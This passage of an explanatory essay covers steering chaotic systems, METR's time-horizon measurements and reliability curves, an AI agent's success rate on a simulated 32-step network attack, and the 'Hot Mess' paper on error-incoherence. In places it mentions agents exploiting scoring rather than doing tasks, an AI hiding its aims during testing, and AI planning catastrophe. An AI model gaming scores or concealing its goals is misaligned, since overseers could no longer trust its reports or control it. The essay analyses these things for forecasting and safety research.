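It is also harder to tell whether an intervention worked in the real atmosphere than in a simulation, where researchers can run the same storm with and without it. If a seeded hurricane weakens, it might have weakened anyway, and nobody can forecast hurricanes well enough to rule that out.

The simulations are good evidence that small pushes can control a chaotic system, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could soon control a hurricane.

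### What steering requires

The controller has to keep measuring. If she stops for five steps, a deviation of 0.01 in the equation above grows about 25-fold, and by then no small change in r can undo it. Similarly, AI Impacts says that a weather controller would have to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew.

She also needs a model that is accurate over a short range. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, the state took about 2.3 circuits on average to change wings, and control rarely succeeded when the forecasts covered fewer than 2.5 circuits. The program needed forecasts that showed a crossing early enough to prevent it, but it didn't need to predict the state a hundred circuits later. Better forecasts would therefore help anyone trying to steer the weather, even if the two-week limit is absolute.

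Then she needs enough power to intervene. In the same experiment, pushes of 0.02 almost always failed and pushes of 0.03 almost always succeeded. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* wrote that anyone who knows a chaotic system well enough can steer it with arbitrarily weak influence. This is true in principle, but weaker influence requires more accurate measurements and a more accurate model, and real instruments have limited accuracy.

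Finally, steering works only if nobody else is pushing the other way with similar strength. Another commenter on the article pointed out that other controllers who measure and correct more often can cancel an outside push with much less intelligence. In the equation, suppose the controller and a rival both adjust r before each step, and neither sees the other's choice until x has moved. If the rival shifts r by 0.1, x ends up 0.019 from the fixed point, and the controller must change r by about 0.19 to bring it back. If the controller is also limited to changes of 0.1, the rival can soon drive x away. She can hold x near the fixed point only if her influence over r is about twice the rival's.

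If both sides have equal influence, the side that wants to disturb x has the advantage because the instability amplifies disturbances. The result would be different if both wanted to hold x steady but at different values, so a forecaster needs to know the rival's goal as well as its strength.

### One nudge and a long chain of events

AI Impacts criticises stories in which an AI plans to cause a catastrophe with a single remark. Such an AI acts only once, so its plan depends on predicting the whole chain of events that follows.

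Suppose each event in the chain multiplies errors by 1.9, as in the equation. After 30 events, an error has grown by a factor of about 230 million. To finish within 0.01 of a target, an agent that acts only at the start needs to know the starting state to within about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. An agent that measures and corrects after every event can stay within 0.01 of the fixed point with measurement errors of 0.004, whether there are 30 events or 30,000.

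With a single nudge, the agent also loses the advantage of a short-range model, because its model must be right about every link in the chain. The people in the chain have their own aims and will respond if events start to go badly for them, but the agent will no longer be there to react.

The nudge would certainly change the future, but it is hard to choose which future. When Sun and colleagues replaced their calculated pushes with random ones, the values in the simulated weather had the same distribution as with no pushes. Even well-aimed pushes usually had to come in series. When Miyoshi and Sun used small pushes and left out those that had not prevented a crossing by themselves, control succeeded much less often, which suggests that the omitted pushes had been adding up.

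A single early act can be enough if errors do not grow along the chain. Someone who pushes the first domino in a well-built row does not need to do anything else. A single act can also be enough if it sets up a self-correcting process that pursues the agent's aim after contact ends, an exception the second commenter allowed for. For example, a visitor who asks a friend for a lift to the airport makes only one request, but the friend keeps adjusting the steering all the way there.

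## AI agents on tasks they only sometimes complete

The last of the outcome forecast's five assumptions is that the controller is reliably competent, which it must be to steer a chaotic system. This assumption failed for KataGo when an opponent provoked its mistakes. It often fails for AI agents (here, language models that act through tools such as a code editor) even without an opponent, because an agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next.

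### Slightly stronger than the supervisor

A programmer who gives a job to a beginner-level assistant can foresee many of its mistakes, because she once made them herself. If the assistant is far better than she is, she can't foresee what it will write, but she can expect the result to work. If it is only slightly better than she is, she would miss many of its mistakes, and it makes too many for her to count on success.

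To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the job is a series of decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. She picks the right option 75 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the assistant's. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

| Assistant's accuracy | How often the assistant is right when they disagree | Chance that it gets ten decisions right in a row |
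|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 57% | 11% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

If the assistant is only guessing, a choice that surprises her is probably a mistake, as it was with RandomBlue, but if it is right 99 per cent of the time, she is probably the one who is wrong. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, she learns very little from a surprise. That assistant has about an 11 per cent chance of getting ten decisions right in a row, compared with about 6 per cent for her, so it still usually fails.

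The programmer also can't conclude that the assistant is strong just because its work baffles her, since it may only be searching where people search badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things can be seen this way. To know which row of the table applies to her, she needs a record of how often the assistant succeeds.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known record of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

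METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

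P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, meaning the task length at which the formula gives one half, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is Elo's formula with the task in place of the opponent, so a longer task counts as a stronger opponent.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The two hours is also the time needed by somebody new to the project, because METR's tasks are self-contained and need no background knowledge. An employee who already knew the code would be quicker.

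The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A forecaster who knows an agent's horizon for software therefore knows little about its chances on other kinds of work.

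METR's 50 per cent horizons for software tasks have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives them as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A METR researcher says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot, and METR was running out of hard tasks.

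In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That account is second-hand, and the figure is probably rough, given how wide the earlier intervals were.

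### From half the time to nearly always

Finishing a week's work half the time is very different from being reliable at it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, shows how large the difference can be. Take its horizon as 16 hours at 50 per cent and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points are enough to fix the curve. Between them the task length changes by a factor of 5.16, while the odds of success change from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so

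k = ln 4 / ln 5.16 ≈ 0.84

The last two rows of the table are arithmetic from this curve, not measurements by METR.

| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

If the curve is right, a model that completes half of all two-day tasks still fails one in ten tasks that take a person a little more than an hour. Its success rate would fall to 10 per cent on tasks that take a person about 215 hours, or more than five working weeks. The longest tasks in the range between those it nearly always completes and those it nearly always fails are about 180 times as long as the shortest.

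METR warns that with the tasks it was then using, none longer than 30 hours, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range, and that METR does not give precise estimates within it. METR thought the tasks could still show that a model was much more capable than the others, but not how much more. The five-week figure therefore extrapolates far beyond the data.

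The low end of the curve is doubtful too. METR (2026) explained that the logistic curve is very sensitive to how well models do on the easiest tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which tends to raise the 50 per cent horizon and lower the 80 per cent one. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves reduces the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and increases the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent.

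Applying both changes in full to Mythos Preview gives a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours 24 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 6 hours 12 minutes. A logistic curve through these points gives a 90 per cent horizon of about four and a half hours and a 99 per cent horizon of nearly two hours. The two largest changes may not belong to the same model, and the other curves need not be logistic. Even so, this shows the 4-minute figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 20 or more.

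METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring one would, by its estimate, take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

This gap in the data matters because some work is worth giving to an AI agent only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, especially where failure is harmful and hard to spot. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability. On the first curve above, the 99 per cent horizon would have to double almost eight times to reach 16 hours, which would take about two years and seven months at one doubling every four months.

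Uncertainty about an agent's horizon also makes its success on a single task harder to predict. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes horizons of both 5 hours and 66 hours. If the model's curve is as steep as the first one for Mythos Preview, its chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours is about 40 per cent with the shorter horizon and about 85 per cent with the longer one.

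### Which tasks, and how many attempts

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate might complete the same half of the tasks every time and never complete the rest, or it might have an even chance at each task. Seeing one attempt at a task is enough to predict every later attempt at it in the first case, but does not help in the second.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. A forecaster who knows only a task's length can predict the outcome no better than a coin toss. If she also knows which third the task belongs to, and attempts at the mixed tasks succeed half the time, she will be right about 83 per cent of the time.

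Repeated attempts help GPT-5 less than you would expect from its average success rate of 50 per cent. An agent with a 50 per cent chance on every attempt at every task would succeed at least once in four tries about 94 per cent of the time. GPT-5 always fails a third of the tasks, so four tries would raise its overall rate only to about 65 per cent.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy for METR's older tasks because a program can score them, but much other work, including some tasks in the November update, has no such test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical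 arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

Newsroom America attributes the difference to how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks where nobody can define success or where success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

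Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the same problem affects forecasts for real work. He compares METR's results, and projections based on them, with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. He thinks agents there manage much shorter tasks than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. METR had found something similar on a smaller scale, with agents doing worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Faster growth on tasks with a clear score is therefore weak evidence about an agent's reliability on tasks without one.

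The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published success counts for a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in later tests the count rose to 6 of 10. The network had no defenders, so these results don't measure how often an agent would succeed against people trying to stop it.

Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the improvement could be chance. If it is real, a small improvement at each step could explain it, because the task has 32 steps. If the steps are equally hard and independent, and the agent gets one try at each, it must succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to have a 30 per cent chance of finishing, and at 98.4 per cent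 to have a 60 per cent chance.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Agents that fail equally often can fail in different ways. An agent that makes the same mistake every time is easy to predict once somebody has noticed the mistake, but if its mistakes vary, a forecaster can only give probabilities. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of AI models' error is of each kind. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

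Hägele and colleagues asked whether highly capable AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by acting in ways that serve no goal. People who worry about misaligned AI mostly have the first kind in mind. The researchers compare the second kind to an industrial accident.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models of several sizes from the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU, a similar set on general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents fixed problems in real software. The researchers also used questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Unless they note otherwise, they collected at least 30 answers to every question from the same model. They then divided the error into two parts:

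error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far its separate answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

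For multiple-choice questions, the model gives a probability for each option, and the researchers use a version of the formula for probabilities:

error = D(y, f̄) + average of D(f̄, f)

Here f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, f̄ is a kind of average over all attempts, and y is the set with 100 per cent on the right option. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

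For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose an agent passes a test with probability p. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1 and the average result is p. Then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

For a single pass-or-fail test, dividing the variance by the error gives p, the success rate, so the error-incoherence equals the success rate. An agent that improves from passing one time in five to three times in five triples its error-incoherence while halving its failure rate.

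The same thing can happen over a whole set of tasks, as two invented models show.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Newer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 80% |

The newer model has a quarter of the older one's error, and its variance is also lower. But its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen much faster than its variance. High error-incoherence therefore means that most of a model's remaining error comes from inconsistency, not that the model is unreliable.

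Averaging several attempts can remove inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging four attempts would therefore reduce the newer model's error from 0.10 to 0.04, but the older model's only from 0.40 to 0.325. The researchers point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it cannot undo its first attempt and start again.

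### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, in every setting where they could measure it. When they sorted questions by the average length of the model's reasoning and divided them into equal groups, the groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. Among the agents fixing software, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

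Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. One commenter on a critique of the paper thought this made the finding trivial, since everybody makes more mistakes on harder tasks. That does not quite follow, because a model can also give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time.

To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. This is better evidence because both halves contain the same questions, but it still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer on attempts where it has already gone wrong. Some questions may also have one answer that looks right after a little thought and several that can seem right after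 a lot, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

By contrast, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. If so, feedback helps here as it did with the simulated weather.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy.

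Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a simpler experiment. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. They trained small models of several sizes to predict the program's next step, then let each model follow its own predictions. Larger models got closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of their remaining error. The researchers conclude that the models were quicker to learn where to go than to learn to keep heading there over many steps.

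They also include a 2023 survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

### What the critics dispute

Soon after the paper appeared, a LessWrong post called *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticized it on several grounds. The author objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used for its measure. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and can't get much done. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent while making hardly any errors, and a rock would score as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. The author asks why anyone should feel reassured that the nearly perfect model won't pursue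 goals that conflict with theirs.

This objection seems right, and the invented models above show the same problem on a smaller scale. To predict whether an agent will succeed, a forecaster should look first at its total error. Error-incoherence can then help her judge whether the remaining failures will repeat.

A commenter raised a related worry that the measure might count excellent play as incoherent when the player randomises. A poker player who bluffs at the right rate, for example, acts differently in identical situations. Whether this counts as incoherence depends on whether the researchers compare actions or results, since a driver who takes a different route every day can still always reach the airport. Hägele and colleagues mostly compared results, such as the option a model chose or the tests its code passed. They measured how much the answers themselves differed only for the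 open-ended safety questions.

The critic also thought that the paper made too much of model size. On the critic's reading, error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The critic had at first overstated this point too, and corrected the post after a comment by David Johnston. The critic also argued that the small models that learned to step downhill missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing some other goal, and that their bias therefore reveals little about AI systems that might pursue one.

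The sharpest disagreement is about future systems. Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves from state to state as it produces text, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the systems that could do this steadily pursue one fixed goal. The critic replies, quoting Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Developers train systems to be useful rather than picking them at random, and they are putting great effort into agents that can work towards a goal for a long time.

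The critic adds that the experiments could not detect an AI that was hiding its aims, because such a system might behave well and make ordinary, inconsistent mistakes while people were testing it.

One commenter defended the paper's reasoning, arguing that if a system became good at achieving almost anything before it had learned the right goal, its failures should be consistent, because it would reliably achieve whatever goal it had learned instead. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that picture, though the commenter called them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. The critic was not persuaded and expected both bias and variance to fall as models improve, but did not know which would fall faster.

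In a reply, the research team conceded part of the criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because it can also mean making few errors, or making related errors within a single attempt, while they had studied only whether errors were consistent across attempts. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent systems, and promised a revision.

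The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and in the revised blog post Hägele and colleagues describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They call the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and they call the effect of long reasoning and action their most robust finding. The paper's abstract still suggests that future AI systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, which goes well beyond what multiple-choice questions and software tests can establish.

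Hägele and colleagues also qualify their conclusion. They believe the training goal in their tasks matched what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and bias could come to dominate its errors. They therefore recommend more research on badly chosen training goals.

The research dates from the summer of 2025, and the models tested are now far behind the best. It is still unclear how the newest models' errors divide between bias and variance, but the simulated network runs show that a 2026 model can succeed at a long task in some runs and fail at it in others. If each run counts as one pass-or-fail test, the share of the agent's error that came from inconsistency (its error-incoherence) rose from 30 to 60 per cent between the two sets of runs. Even so, the agent in the later runs was a greater danger to an undefended network.
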